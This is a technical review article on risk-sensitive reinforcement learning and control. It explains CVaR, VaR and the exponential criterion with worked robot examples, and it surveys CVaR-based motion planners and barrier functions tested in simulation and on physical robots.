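# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and control: CVaR training in simulation and its use on physical machines

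## Background: random returns, two kinds of uncertainty, and CVaR

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Control theory addresses much the same problem but usually starts from equations that describe the machine. The standard aim in both fields is the best average outcome. Risk-sensitive methods replace that average with a quantity that gives bad outcomes more weight. This is most often the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

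Prashanth and Fu (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search*, motivate risk-sensitive objectives with the everyday example of a commuter who has an important early meeting and takes a route that is slower on average because it is unlikely to suffer a huge delay from an overturned lorry. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, apply similar reasoning to machines. Hearing that a self-driving car does not crash on average would hardly reassure a passenger, but a car that planned only for the worst case would never drive at all. CVaR has a single parameter that sets how far the objective lies between the average and the worst case.

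### Policies and returns

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the decision maker observes the system's state and picks an action. The system then produces a reward (or a cost) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. One of Prashanth and Fu's textbook examples is a spider hunting a fly along a line, where the state is the distance between them. At each step the fly hops one unit left or right, with probability p each, and otherwise stays still. If the spider is two or more units away, it always jumps closer. At a distance of one it can jump or wait, and it catches the fly soonest on average by jumping if p is below 1/3 and waiting if p is above 1/3.

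That rule, which specifies what to do in each state, is called a policy. A policy may also be random, giving each action a probability. Random policies suit learning algorithms because the algorithms can adjust a probability by small amounts.

The return is the total reward of one episode, usually with later rewards discounted. If the spider receives a reward of −1 per step, its return without discounting is minus the number of steps the hunt takes. This number varies from hunt to hunt even under the best policy, because the fly hops at random. A risk-neutral method evaluates a policy by its expected return alone.

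A policy with a higher expected return can also carry a risk of large loss. Suppose a delivery robot has two policies. Policy A takes a longer route on tarmac and always returns 10. Policy B takes a short cut over a gravel ramp. It returns 13 with probability 0.95 and -40 with probability 0.05, when the robot slides off the edge. The expected return of B is 0.95 × 13 - 0.05 × 40 = 10.35, so a risk-neutral method chooses B. On average, B returns 0.35 more per trip than A, but it wrecks the robot about once in twenty trips.

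### Learning from trials

A designer who knows every probability in the process can calculate a good policy. Reinforcement learning is for cases where the learner sees only samples. Many of its methods combine an actor and a critic. The actor is the adjustable policy, often a neural network, and the critic is a learned estimate of the expected return from a given state. An actor can also learn without a critic, directly from the returns of whole episodes, but Prashanth and Fu point out that those returns are noisy. A critic reduces the noise but introduces bias because its estimates are approximate.

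On-policy methods learn only from data the current policy gathered. The algorithm runs the policy for a batch of episodes, uses them to estimate which change would improve the policy, makes that change, then discards the batch and repeats. Off-policy methods store episodes and learn from them repeatedly, including those from earlier policies.

The difference is mostly in how many crashes each learner needs. Suppose an on-policy learner uses 100 episodes per update and, for now, slides off the ramp as often as policy B. Each update then takes about five crashes, and 200 updates take about a thousand. In a simulator, these crashes take only computing time. On a physical robot, they mean a thousand repairs, which would be too expensive. An off-policy learner can use the same crash in many updates. But its stored returns come from earlier policies, so it cannot simply average them, or the worst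 of them, to estimate the current policy's performance. It typically relies instead on a critic that learns from single steps, and a critic can have systematic errors. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) addresses one of these, the tendency of off-policy critics to overestimate.

Damage costs money and can also impair learning. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a small-scale rally car on real ground, and warn that catastrophic failures during training can slow learning and limit the quality of the final policy.

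### Chance and ignorance

The robot's chance of sliding off the ramp can involve two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice) is chance in the environment itself, such as loose stones shifting unpredictably under the wheels. When engineers have logged ten thousand crossings and put the rate of slides at 5 per cent, ten thousand more would make that estimate slightly more precise but would not make the outcome of the next crossing any easier to predict. Epistemic uncertainty is the learner's own ignorance, and more crossings reduce it. If a new robot has crossed twenty times without a slide, twenty crossings are too few to distinguish a true rate of 1 per cent from one of 10. Even at a true rate of 5 per cent, the robot would have about a 36 per cent chance of making twenty clean crossings.

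*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) makes the same distinction for a Markov decision process, where epistemic uncertainty comes from too few observations and aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment that further observation does not reduce. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* lists three sources of aleatoric uncertainty in reinforcement learning: random rewards, random transitions and the policy's random choices.

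A risk measure accounts only for outcomes in the learner's distribution of returns. Based on its twenty clean crossings, the new robot would predict a return of 13 from the ramp with certainty, so the average of its worst outcomes would also be 13. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (2026), which trains policies for robots with an arm on a moving base, states that its own method has this limit, because relying on the critic's distribution of returns assumes that all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Stachowicz and Levine add a separate estimator of epistemic uncertainty, so their risk-sensitive objective steers the car away from states unlike those in its data.

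The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model one is using. A coin toss is the standard example of pure chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Similarly, a robot with a camera that could pick out the loose stones might be able to predict some of what would otherwise seem like bad luck.

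*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric and yet does not shrink with any amount of the usual data, although one observation of a different kind removes it. A robot that drives only in dry weather has this kind of uncertainty about frost. A robot that trains only in a simulator arguably has it too, since no number of simulated crossings will reveal the friction of the real gravel.

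Measuring the two kinds separately is even harder. *Position* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, cites results in which estimators meant for aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimators meant for epistemic uncertainty, and concludes that no exact split is possible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for more concepts than two terms can cover. These objections weaken any claim to have measured each kind precisely, but they are much less of a problem for identifying what varied during a policy's training, which is usually the more important question for a robot.

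### VaR and CVaR

Let R be the return and α the risk level, the fraction of worst outcomes to consider. The value at risk (VaR) is the return at the boundary of that fraction, defined as the smallest x for which P(R ≤ x) ≥ α. For policy B at α = 0.1, the crash has a probability of only 0.05, so the boundary lies among the successful trips and VaR is 13. By this measure B is better than A, whose VaR is 10. B's VaR would still be 13 if the penalty for the crash were 40,000 instead of 40.

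Majumdar and Pavone give a starker example. One option costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3, VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so minimising VaR selects the second.

CVaR is the average return over the whole of the worst fraction α. Half of the worst tenth of B's outcomes are crashes and the other half are ordinary trips, so

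CVaR = (0.05 × (-40) + 0.05 × 13) / 0.1 = -13.5.

A's CVaR is 10 at every level, and A is now clearly the better policy. In general, CVaR is the average of all the quantiles of the return from 0 up to α. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, regard this as its most fundamental form. CVaR is also called expected shortfall or average value at risk. It equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0. The table shows how policy B's CVaR changes between these extremes, and an extra column shows a common mistake.

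| α | VaR of B | CVaR of B | Mean of B's returns at or below VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 10.35 | 10.35 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 7.7 | 10.35 |
| 0.25 | 13 | 2.4 | 10.35 |
| 0.1 | 13 | -13.5 | 10.35 |
| 0.05 | -40 | -40 | -40 |

For any α from 0.05 upwards, B's CVaR is 13 - 2.65/α, which falls below 10 once α drops under about 0.88. Because B's mean is only slightly higher, even very mild caution is enough to prefer the tarmac.

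A designer can maximise CVaR itself or maximise the mean subject to a constraint on CVaR, and the two approaches can select different policies. If CVaR at α = 0.1 must stay above -20, policy B meets the constraint and is chosen for its higher mean. If CVaR must stay above zero, only policy A qualifies.

### The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula

Computing CVaR from its definition means finding the boundary of the tail first, and the boundary moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round this. They wrote for financial losses; in terms of returns their formula is

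CVaR = max over η of { η - E[(η - R)⁺] / α },

where E is the expected value and (η - R)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of the threshold η, or zero if it does not fall short. For policy B at α = 0.1, set η = 13. Ordinary trips have no shortfall and a crash has a shortfall of 53, so the expected shortfall below the threshold is 0.05 × 53 = 2.65. Dividing by 0.1 gives 26.5, and 13 - 26.5 = -13.5, as before.

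The expression is largest at η = 13. When η rises by one unit, the first term adds 1 to the expression and the second subtracts the probability of a return below η, divided by α. Between -40 and 13 that probability is 0.05, so the expression rises by 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 per unit. Above 13 every outcome is below η, and the expression falls by 9 per unit. Its value is -20 at η = 0, -13.5 at η = 13 and -22.5 at η = 14. In general, the expression stops rising where the probability of a return below η reaches α, and that point is VaR.

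The formula is useful for learning because, once η is fixed, only an ordinary expected value remains, and an algorithm can estimate it by averaging over sampled episodes. The algorithm can also improve the policy and the threshold η together. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that this joint search finds the decision with the best CVaR, along with the matching VaR. For portfolios, they showed that the sampled version reduces to linear programming.

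### When outcomes are discrete

Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a loss distribution without jumps and left the other cases for later. Policy B has a discrete loss distribution, so this assumption excludes it. Acerbi and Tasche later proved, in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2002), that the formula also holds for discrete distributions, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to them as well.

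When the distribution function has no jumps, CVaR is the mean of the returns at or below VaR. Many papers use this as the definition, as Prashanth and Fu do in terms of costs. This definition fails for policy B at α = 0.1, where VaR is 13. Every outcome is at or below 13, so the "tail" is the entire distribution, with a mean of 10.35. The criterion is then the same as the risk-neutral one and picks the ramp. Counting only returns strictly below VaR errs in the other direction. It gives -40, which is the average over the worst 5% of outcomes rather than the worst 10%.

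The exact CVaR includes only as much of the probability at VaR as is needed to fill the tail. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes this as splitting the atom of probability at VaR. In *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist write CVaR as a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it. For B, the weights are equal, half on 13 and half on -40. In *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, Oliveira (2026) works through a textbook problem where the conditional mean also differs from the exact CVaR, giving a loss of 20 instead of 30.

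CVaR can be estimated reliably from sampled episodes by sorting the returns and averaging the lowest fraction α of them. Out of 1,000 runs of policy B, about 50 will be crashes, so the worst 100 contain roughly 50 crashes and 50 good trips, and their average is close to -13.5. Acerbi and Tasche proved that this average converges to CVaR as the sample grows, even when the sample estimate of VaR does not converge. Averaging every return at or below the hundredth-worst gives the wrong answer here, because that return is 13 and none of the 1,000 runs exceeds it. Robots often produce tied returns like these, for instance when the reward is a fixed bonus for success and a fixed penalty for a fall.

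### Coherence

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have. Majumdar and Pavone explain these properties by imagining an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, with the size of the deposit as the measured risk.

- Monotonicity: a robot that costs at least as much as another in every circumstance needs at least as large a deposit.
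- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that cost.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all costs by a positive number multiplies the deposit by the same number.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is never larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

CVaR has all four properties, but VaR violates subadditivity, for example when two robots follow policy B independently. At α = 0.08, each robot alone has a VaR of 13, because the probability of a crash is only 0.05. The probability that at least one of them crashes is 0.0975, which is above 0.08, so the VaR of their joint return is 13 - 40 = -27, far below the sum of their separate VaRs, 26. The faulty "mean at or below VaR" also violates subadditivity, giving 10.35 for each robot but about -28.4 for the pair. The exact CVaR is about -20.1 for each robot and -28.7 for the pair. The pair's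 CVaR is higher than the sum of the separate values, about -40, so pooling reduces the measured risk.

Variance alone violates all four properties. A certain loss of a million has zero variance and so would require no deposit, which violates both monotonicity and translation invariance. Doubling every cost quadruples the variance, which violates positive homogeneity. Adding a second robot that always crashes when the first one does also quadruples it, which violates subadditivity.

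Many robotics papers therefore use the expected cost plus a multiple of the variance. This restores translation invariance, since a fixed extra cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged. Majumdar and Pavone wrongly list this property among those the measure lacks. The measure still lacks the other three properties, and the failure of monotonicity is the most awkward. Suppose a policy C returns 10 with probability 0.95 and 63 with probability 0.05. It never does worse than A, but its two outcomes lie 53 apart, just like those of B, so it has the same variance, about 133. With a weight of 1 on the variance, the measure prefers A to C, because variance penalizes returns above the mean as heavily as returns below it.

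Researchers disagree about how binding the axioms are. Acerbi and Tasche call something a risk measure only if it satisfies all four, and they compare using VaR to measuring temperature with a barometer. Majumdar and Pavone want the same four for robots, plus two more that lead to the narrower family of distortion risk measures, which average the returns after a fixed reweighting of their quantiles. They are less sure about subadditivity in low-level control. A humanoid may receive one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target, but it cannot do the balancing task or the looking task alone, so it is unclear what spreading the risk between them would mean. For training a single robot, monotonicity seems to be the most important property to keep.

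### Signs and risk levels

Papers on CVaR differ in two conventions, and mixing them up can reverse a result. Some papers measure rewards, where the bad tail is on the left, and others measure costs, where it is on the right. In either case, a cautious risk level may be near 0 or near 1, depending on the paper.

| Work | Random quantity | Cautious level | Level for the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
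| Rockafellar and Uryasev | loss | near 1 | 0.9 |
| Prashanth and Fu | cost | near 1 | 0.9 |
| Acerbi and Tasche | profit, with the sign of the result reversed | near 0 | 0.1 |
| Majumdar and Pavone | cost | near 0 | 0.1 |

When the tail is computed exactly, policy B has a CVaR of +13.5 at these levels in all four conventions. A reward convention without the reversal gives -13.5. Some papers use a different scale, such as *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, where the risk setting runs from -1 to 1. A level of 0.9 can therefore mean strong caution in one paper and near-indifference to risk in another. From here on, R is always a reward, a higher CVaR is better, and a smaller α means more caution. Figures from other conventions are converted to match.

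## Risk-sensitive control with a known model

Control theorists computed cautious policies from known equations and probabilities decades before roboticists adopted CVaR. Researchers still use the theorists' exponential risk measure alongside CVaR.

### The exponential criterion

Howard and Matheson introduced the criterion for Markov decision processes in 1972. Jacobson applied it to linear systems in 1973, and in 1981 Whittle extended the theory to controllers that see the state only through noisy measurements. Let C be the total cost of an episode, so that C = -R. The quantity to minimise is

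J = (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)],

where a larger positive θ means more caution. The exponential inflates large costs far more than small ones, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of cost.

For small θ, exp(θC) is about 1 + θC + θ²C²/2. Taking the expected value, then the logarithm, and dividing by θ gives

J = E[C] + (θ/2) Var[C] + terms in θ² and above.

When the risk parameter is near zero, the exponential criterion is approximately the mean cost plus a multiple of the variance. Because the exponential function is always increasing, the criterion avoids the worst fault of that measure, which is that it can give a worse value to a policy that never costs more than another.

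The table applies the criterion to policy B from the background section. This policy takes the short cut, and its return is 13 on 95 per cent of trips and -40 on the rest. The second column gives -J, which is on the same scale as the return.

| θ | Risk-adjusted return of B | Mean minus θ/2 times the variance | Reweighted crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 10.35 | 10.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 9.57 | 9.68 | 0.08 |
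| 0.03 | 7.06 | 8.35 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | -10.95 | 3.68 | 0.91 |

Policy A, the tarmac route, has a value of 10 at every θ and overtakes B at θ of about 0.005. By θ = 0.1, the variance formula is badly wrong.

The last column comes from a duality that Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, use to explain why the criterion gives robust policies. In terms of costs,

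J = max over Q of { E_Q[C] - D(Q, P)/θ },

where P is the true distribution of episodes, Q is any alternative, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far Q departs from P. An imaginary adversary can make crashes more likely but pays a price for doing so, and the price falls as θ grows. In a simulated test, Noorani and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pole of length 0.5 and then changed the length to anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The risk-neutral controller got much worse, and the risk-sensitive one held up better.

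The appropriate value of θ depends on the units of cost. If an engineer switches from euros to cents without changing θ, the policy becomes a hundred times more risk-averse.

### Linear systems and worst-case control

Jacobson's case, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose a vehicle is a distance x from its target. The controller pushes it by u and a gust pushes it by w, where w has mean 0 and variance 1, so the vehicle ends at x + u + w. The cost is u² + (x + u + w)².

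The expected cost is u² + (x + u)² + 1, so the risk-neutral controller pushes back half the distance, u = -x/2. The gust only adds a constant to the expected cost, so an ordinary linear-quadratic controller acts the same in calm air as in a storm.

With the exponential criterion, averaging over the gust leaves a different expression to minimise, apart from a constant:

u² + (x + u)² / (1 - 2θ).

The controller now gives extra weight to ending far from the target, and the best push is u = -x/(2 - 2θ). This push corrects two thirds of the distance at θ = 0.25 and nearly all of it as θ approaches 0.5. More caution therefore makes the controller stiffer, which an engineer may not expect.

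A solution exists only for θ below 0.5. The exponential of the cost grows like exp(θw²) for large gusts, while their probability falls only like exp(-w²/2). At or above the limit, the expected value is therefore infinite for every push, and the criterion can't be used to choose between them. Whittle called this "neurotic breakdown". The limit is lower for longer tasks because the effects of early gusts carry forward. If the vehicle incurs the same kind of cost at every step, the limit is about 0.29 for two steps and approaches 0.25 for very long runs.

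The breakdown point also links risk-sensitive control to worst-case control. If the gust w is chosen by an opponent who maximises the cost minus γ²w², instead of being random, then against the opponent's best choice the controller has to minimise u² + (x + u)²/(1 - 1/γ²). This is the same problem as before, with γ² = 1/(2θ). H-infinity control looks for a controller that keeps the cost below γ² times the total squared disturbance, whatever the disturbance is. The smallest achievable γ corresponds to the θ at which the exponential criterion breaks down. Glover and Doyle worked out the general relation in the 1980s.

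An engineer can therefore adjust θ to move between average-case and worst-case design. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, write that worst-case methods have been tremendously successful in aerospace. They consider such methods suitable when engineers know the disturbance bounds well, the bounds do not shift unexpectedly, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use.

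### Learning with exponentials

Under this criterion, the recursion for a state's value takes the logarithm after averaging over next states, so an estimate from one sampled next state is biased. A critic can avoid this bias by learning the exponential itself, whose recursion uses a plain average. But 32-bit floating-point numbers, the usual format in neural networks, overflow just above exp(88), so a cost of 89 is too large at θ = 1.

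Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, demonstrated the problem on a simulated pole-balancing task. A critic that learned the exponential directly found the optimal policy at only one of the four risk-parameter values they tried. Their critic outputs the exponent instead. They also split each update into a factor between -1 and 1 and a single exponential, which they normalise and clip. With these changes, learning succeeded at all four values.

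Granados and Pacheco then tested their off-policy method on three simulated swimming and running robots. One stretch of each track added random reward with a mean of zero, so a risk-neutral learner had no reason to avoid it. The new method mostly avoided that stretch. It earned returns comparable to those of other risk-averse methods and beat an earlier exponential method by Noorani and colleagues on every task. They concede that updates may still be unstable in some settings and that each task needs its own risk parameter.

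*Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) eliminates the exponential. It reapplies the risk measure at each step and uses the adversary formula above to replace the log of the averaged exponential with an ordinary average under a learned model of the next state, minus a penalty. The replacement is exact only if the model gives bad outcomes more than their true probability, as the adversary's distribution does. However, training fits the model to the transitions that actually occur, which removes this extra weight on bad outcomes.

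According to the paper's analysis, a critic with a perfectly fitted model equals an ordinary risk-neutral critic plus a term for how unpredictable the next state is. To return to units of reward, the algorithm then divides by a number that is negative for a cautious agent. This turns the term into a bonus for unpredictability, when caution requires a penalty. In a grid world with a cliff, the cautious agent kept furthest from the edge, taking 17.0 steps on average against 15.0 for the risk-seeking one. But transitions in that world are deterministic, so the bonus could equally explain the longer and more variable routes. On historical share prices from 2021 to 2023, the chosen cautious version gained 22 per cent, while a CVaR method with a distributional critic gained 47 per cent with a smaller maximum loss from a peak.

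### Axioms for a robot's risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone argue that roboticists should choose between such measures by agreeing on axioms, as researchers in finance did. To the four properties of coherence they add two more:

- Comonotone additivity: if two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both is the sum of the separate deposits, since neither robot can offset the other's failures.
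- Law invariance: two tasks with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit.

Each of the resulting distortion risk measures is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. For example, half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.1 gives policy B a value of about -1.6.

The exponential criterion satisfies only monotonicity, translation invariance and law invariance. At θ = 0.01, policy B is worth 9.57. Doubling every cost and reward raises its worth to 16.99, not the 19.13 that positive homogeneity requires. The criterion also violates subadditivity, because two robots that follow B and always crash together have the same doubled outcomes and are therefore worth less together than the sum of their separate values.

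Majumdar and Pavone also point out that every coherent measure equals the worst expected cost over some set of probability distributions, so it protects against errors in the probabilities. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. At α = 0.1, B's chance of a crash can rise from 0.05 to 0.5. This protection is a good reason to use CVaR instead of VaR, but a weak reason to reject the exponential criterion, which also protects against errors in the probabilities.

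Positive homogeneity seems the most doubtful of the six axioms. Doubling the money at stake changes the actual loss, unlike the change of units that Majumdar and Pavone use to defend the axiom. A company that can absorb the loss of one robot, for example, may not survive the loss of a hundred. The deposit argument also assumes that costs are in money, but many controllers minimise quantities such as squared joint angles, which have no monetary value. Majumdar and Pavone's doubts about subadditivity in low-level control extend to comonotone additivity.

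The mean and the worst case both satisfy all six axioms, so a designer who accepts them still has to decide how cautious the robot should be. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the risk measure from how people judge risk in the same task. Wang and Chapman think the right measure depends on the application. Tasks with many steps add a further complication, because CVaR of the whole return is not time-consistent.

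### CVaR-constrained motion planning

Motion planners often use CVaR to limit collision risk and keep an ordinary cost as the objective. Samuelson and Yang (2018), in *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, defined safety risk as the CVaR of a distance. Hakobyan, Kim and Yang (2019), in *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control Using CVaR-Constrained Optimization*, built a planner on this idea for a robot among randomly moving obstacles.

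The planner has two stages. First, RRT*, an algorithm that grows a tree of random paths and keeps improving the best one, produces a reference path. A receding-horizon controller (also known as model predictive control) then follows this path by optimising the next several steps, carrying out only the first, and starting again from the new state.

The controller needs a prediction of where each obstacle may be at each step, which it uses to limit how deep inside an obstacle the robot might end up. *Learning-Based Distributionally Robust Motion Control with Gaussian Processes* (Hakobyan and Yang, 2020) defines the loss as the distance from the robot to the nearest safe point, which is zero if the robot is outside the obstacle. It requires the average loss over the worst fraction α of predictions to stay below a tolerance δ.

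The problem nests three optimisations: choosing the controls, choosing the threshold η in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, and finding the nearest safe point. The planner reduces it in three steps to a form that a standard solver can handle.

1. The constraint holds if any threshold satisfies it, so the solver can choose η along with the controls.
2. An average over sampled obstacle positions replaces the expected value.
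3. If the obstacle has flat faces, the shortest way out is through the nearest one. A yes-or-no variable for each face lets the solver pick it.

The result is a mixed-integer convex program. The yes-or-no variables make it slow to solve when there are many samples, faces and time steps.

Suppose that in one of ten sampled futures the robot ends up 0.3 m inside an obstacle, and in the other nine it stays clear. The CVaR of the loss is 0.3 m at α = 0.1 and 0.15 m at α = 0.2. With a limit of δ = 0.2 m, the plan fails at α = 0.1 and passes at α = 0.2. A chance constraint limits only the probability of a collision, so it would not distinguish an overlap of 0.3 m from one of 3 m.

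Whether the depth of a collision should matter is debatable. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints adequate for yes-or-no events such as collisions. A plan that is certain to end 0.1 m inside an obstacle has a CVaR of 0.1 m, so it satisfies the constraint if the tolerance δ is 0.2 m. If δ = 0, the constraint allows no overlap in any predicted future, so α has no effect. α and δ alone therefore do not determine the probability of collision.

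Hakobyan, Kim and Yang tested the planner in simulation on a quadrotor model with 12 state variables. Hakobyan and Yang later dealt with faulty predictions by requiring the CVaR limit to hold for every distribution within a chosen distance of the forecast. Their controller learns an obstacle's motion from its past movement, so its forecasts go wrong when, say, a car turns abruptly. In a simulated race, the robust controller stayed safe under moderate forecast errors, while the standard version did not. *Distributionally robust risk map for learning-based motion planning and control* (2021) applies the same protection to a map of collision risk around the robot.

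Limiting the risk at each step does little to limit the risk over the whole trajectory, because small risks accumulate. In *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023) place a single CVaR constraint on the entire planning horizon. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) describes another approach, which applies CVaR to the worst moment of the trajectory.

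### Safety analysis with CVaR

*Risk-Sensitive Safety Analysis Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman et al., 2021) also uses the worst moment of each trajectory, but to find which starting states are safe enough. In a stormwater tank, for example, the random quantity is the greatest overflow at any time during the storm, given a starting level and a control policy. A starting level belongs to the safe set if some policy keeps the CVaR of that overflow below a chosen limit.

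Computing this set exactly is hard, because the best action can depend on how high the water has already been. Chapman and colleagues compute a smaller set that is guaranteed to lie inside the true one, using an upper bound on the CVaR. A bound of this type follows from the exponential criterion. If g is the overflow at time t and m is a positive number, then

CVaR of the greatest overflow ≤ (1/m) log( E[sum over t of exp(mg)] / α ).

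The right-hand side contains only the expected value of a sum, which standard dynamic programming can minimise. Since α appears outside the expected value, the same solution works for every risk level.

The bound makes the method more cautious. With 25 time points, α = 0.1 and m = 10 per metre, it overstates a constant level by about 0.55 m. Raising m tightens the bound but produces the same very large exponentials that cause problems for the learning methods. Chapman and colleagues demonstrated their method numerically on a stormwater system and a thermostat-controlled load, not on a robot.

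### Planners on physical robots

Researchers have tested several model-based planners on physical robots. Fan and colleagues' *STEP* (2021) plans routes over rough ground for wheeled and legged robots. The robot builds a map that records its uncertainty about the terrain, and the planner uses CVaR to estimate how bad each area could be to cross. A model predictive controller then finds a fast path that fits the robot's dynamics and stays within the risk limits. The team ran the system in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition for underground robots. Dixit's doctoral thesis, *Risk-Aware Planning and Control in Extreme Environments* (2023), reports extensive tests of this kind of terrain assessment in tunnels, urban spaces and caves. These trials were demanding, but the competition was not a controlled comparison of CVaR with the mean.

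*Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) more directly compares a planner with and without CVaR. The ordinary planner simulates many random control sequences and combines them according to their costs. The risk-aware version adds CVaR, uses the vehicle's nonlinear equations without linearizing them, and doesn't assume a particular noise distribution. In simulations and experiments with an autonomous vehicle, it achieved similar lap times to the ordinary planner with significantly fewer collisions. It ran at up to 80 Hz, or one new plan every 12.5 milliseconds.

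Nishimura and colleagues (2020) used the exponential criterion to control a robot moving among people. A learned model, Trajectron++, forecast several possible paths for each pedestrian, and the controller sampled from those forecasts to choose its actions. The team tested it in simulation and in a real-world experiment, and reported safe navigation in scenes with more than 50 people. They could adjust how closely the robot passed people by changing the risk parameter at run time, without retraining. The KAIST doctoral thesis *Risk-aware motion planning with CVaR maps for collision avoidance in dynamic environments* also applied a planner of this family to a real autonomous car.

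Other results come only from simulation. In *Risk-Averse Receding Horizon Motion Planning for Obstacle Avoidance using Coherent Risk Measures* (2022), a simulated quadcopter had to pass a 2 by 1 by 4 m box that shifted and rotated at random. At more risk-averse settings, the quadcopter left more room around every position the box might take.

### CVaR barrier functions

A barrier function lets a controller enforce safety one moment at a time, without planning a whole trajectory. Let h be the squared distance between the robot and an obstacle, minus the square of their combined radii, so that h is negative during a collision. The controller must keep

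H = (rate of change of h) + k × h

at or above zero, where k is a positive constant. The robot may approach quickly while h is large and must slow down as h shrinks. If the obstacle's motion is random, so is H, and a CVaR barrier function requires the CVaR of H to be at least zero.

*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines this constraint with a learned policy. If H is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the constraint reduces to μ ≥ 1.755σ at α = 0.1 and to the looser μ ≥ 0.798σ at α = 0.5. The control input changes μ linearly and does not affect σ, so the safe controls satisfy linear inequalities, and a small quadratic program can find the safe control nearest to the one the policy proposed. Obstacles in the simulator may go forward or swerve left or right, and the program includes a separate inequality for each possibility.

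The policy also outputs a risk level and an extra safety margin for each of the three nearest obstacles. Training passes gradients through the quadratic program, so the policy learns when to be cautious. In a simulated 12 m square with 20 moving obstacles, the robot reached its goal in 97.0 per cent of 500 episodes. With a CVaR barrier that used a fixed risk level and no learning, the success rate was 54.6 per cent. With 30 obstacles, the success rates were 88.2 and 40.4 per cent, respectively.

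The paper's ablation study gives a better idea of what CVaR itself contributed:

| Version | Success rate with 20 obstacles |
|---|---|
| No safety layer | 80.4% |
| Fixed risk level, fixed margin | 84.8% |
| Learned risk level, fixed margin | 85.4% |
| Fixed risk level, learned margin | 92.0% |
| Learned risk level, learned margin | 97.0% |

Most of the gain came with the learned margins. Learning the risk level added five percentage points when the margin was also learned, but almost nothing otherwise.

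The formal safety guarantee is also much weaker than the observed success rate. At the experiment's settings, the theorem guarantees safety with a probability of about 0.8 per step. An average successful run in the main comparison lasted 6.86 seconds, or about 69 steps, and over that many steps the guaranteed probability falls to 0.8^69, about two in ten million. By the paper's simpler rule, a 95 per cent guarantee over the same run would need a risk budget of about 0.0007 per step, whereas the experiment used 0.5. The program also relaxes its constraints when no safe control exists. The evidence for safety therefore comes from the simulation, in which the controller received the true distribution of the obstacles' motion.

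### What the model has to provide

A real robot has to estimate that distribution, using either a forecaster for the people and vehicles around it, as in Nishimura and colleagues' work, or a map with accurate error bars, as in STEP. It also needs equations for its own motion, a geometric description of what counts as unsafe, and enough computing power to solve a new problem many times a second. Model-free learning needs only actions, observations and rewards, and after training its policy usually runs in a single pass through a network.

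A planner with a known model can account for a crash that has never happened, while a model-free learner has to sample crashes before it can estimate how severe they are. The planner can do this only if its model includes the crash, since lowering α cannot make up for an outcome that the forecaster left out. Distributionally robust planners address part of this problem, but someone still has to choose how large a forecast error to plan for.

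## Risk over several steps: why CVaR resists dynamic programming

Most reinforcement learning relies on dynamic programming, which breaks a task into single steps and chooses the best action at each one using the value of what follows. This works for the expected return but not for the CVaR of the return. Researchers have tried three main fixes: tracking a threshold alongside the state, reapplying the risk measure at every step, and tracking a risk level alongside the state. The third was popular for years before a counterexample showed that it can fail.

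### Why the expected return splits into steps

Let V(s) be the best expected return from state s onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of E[r + γV(s')],

where a is the action, r the next reward, s' the next state and γ the discount factor, a number up to 1 that shrinks later rewards. The equation holds because the average over all outcomes equals the average of the branch averages, weighted by the probability of each branch. The learner can therefore store one number per state and ignore how the robot got there.

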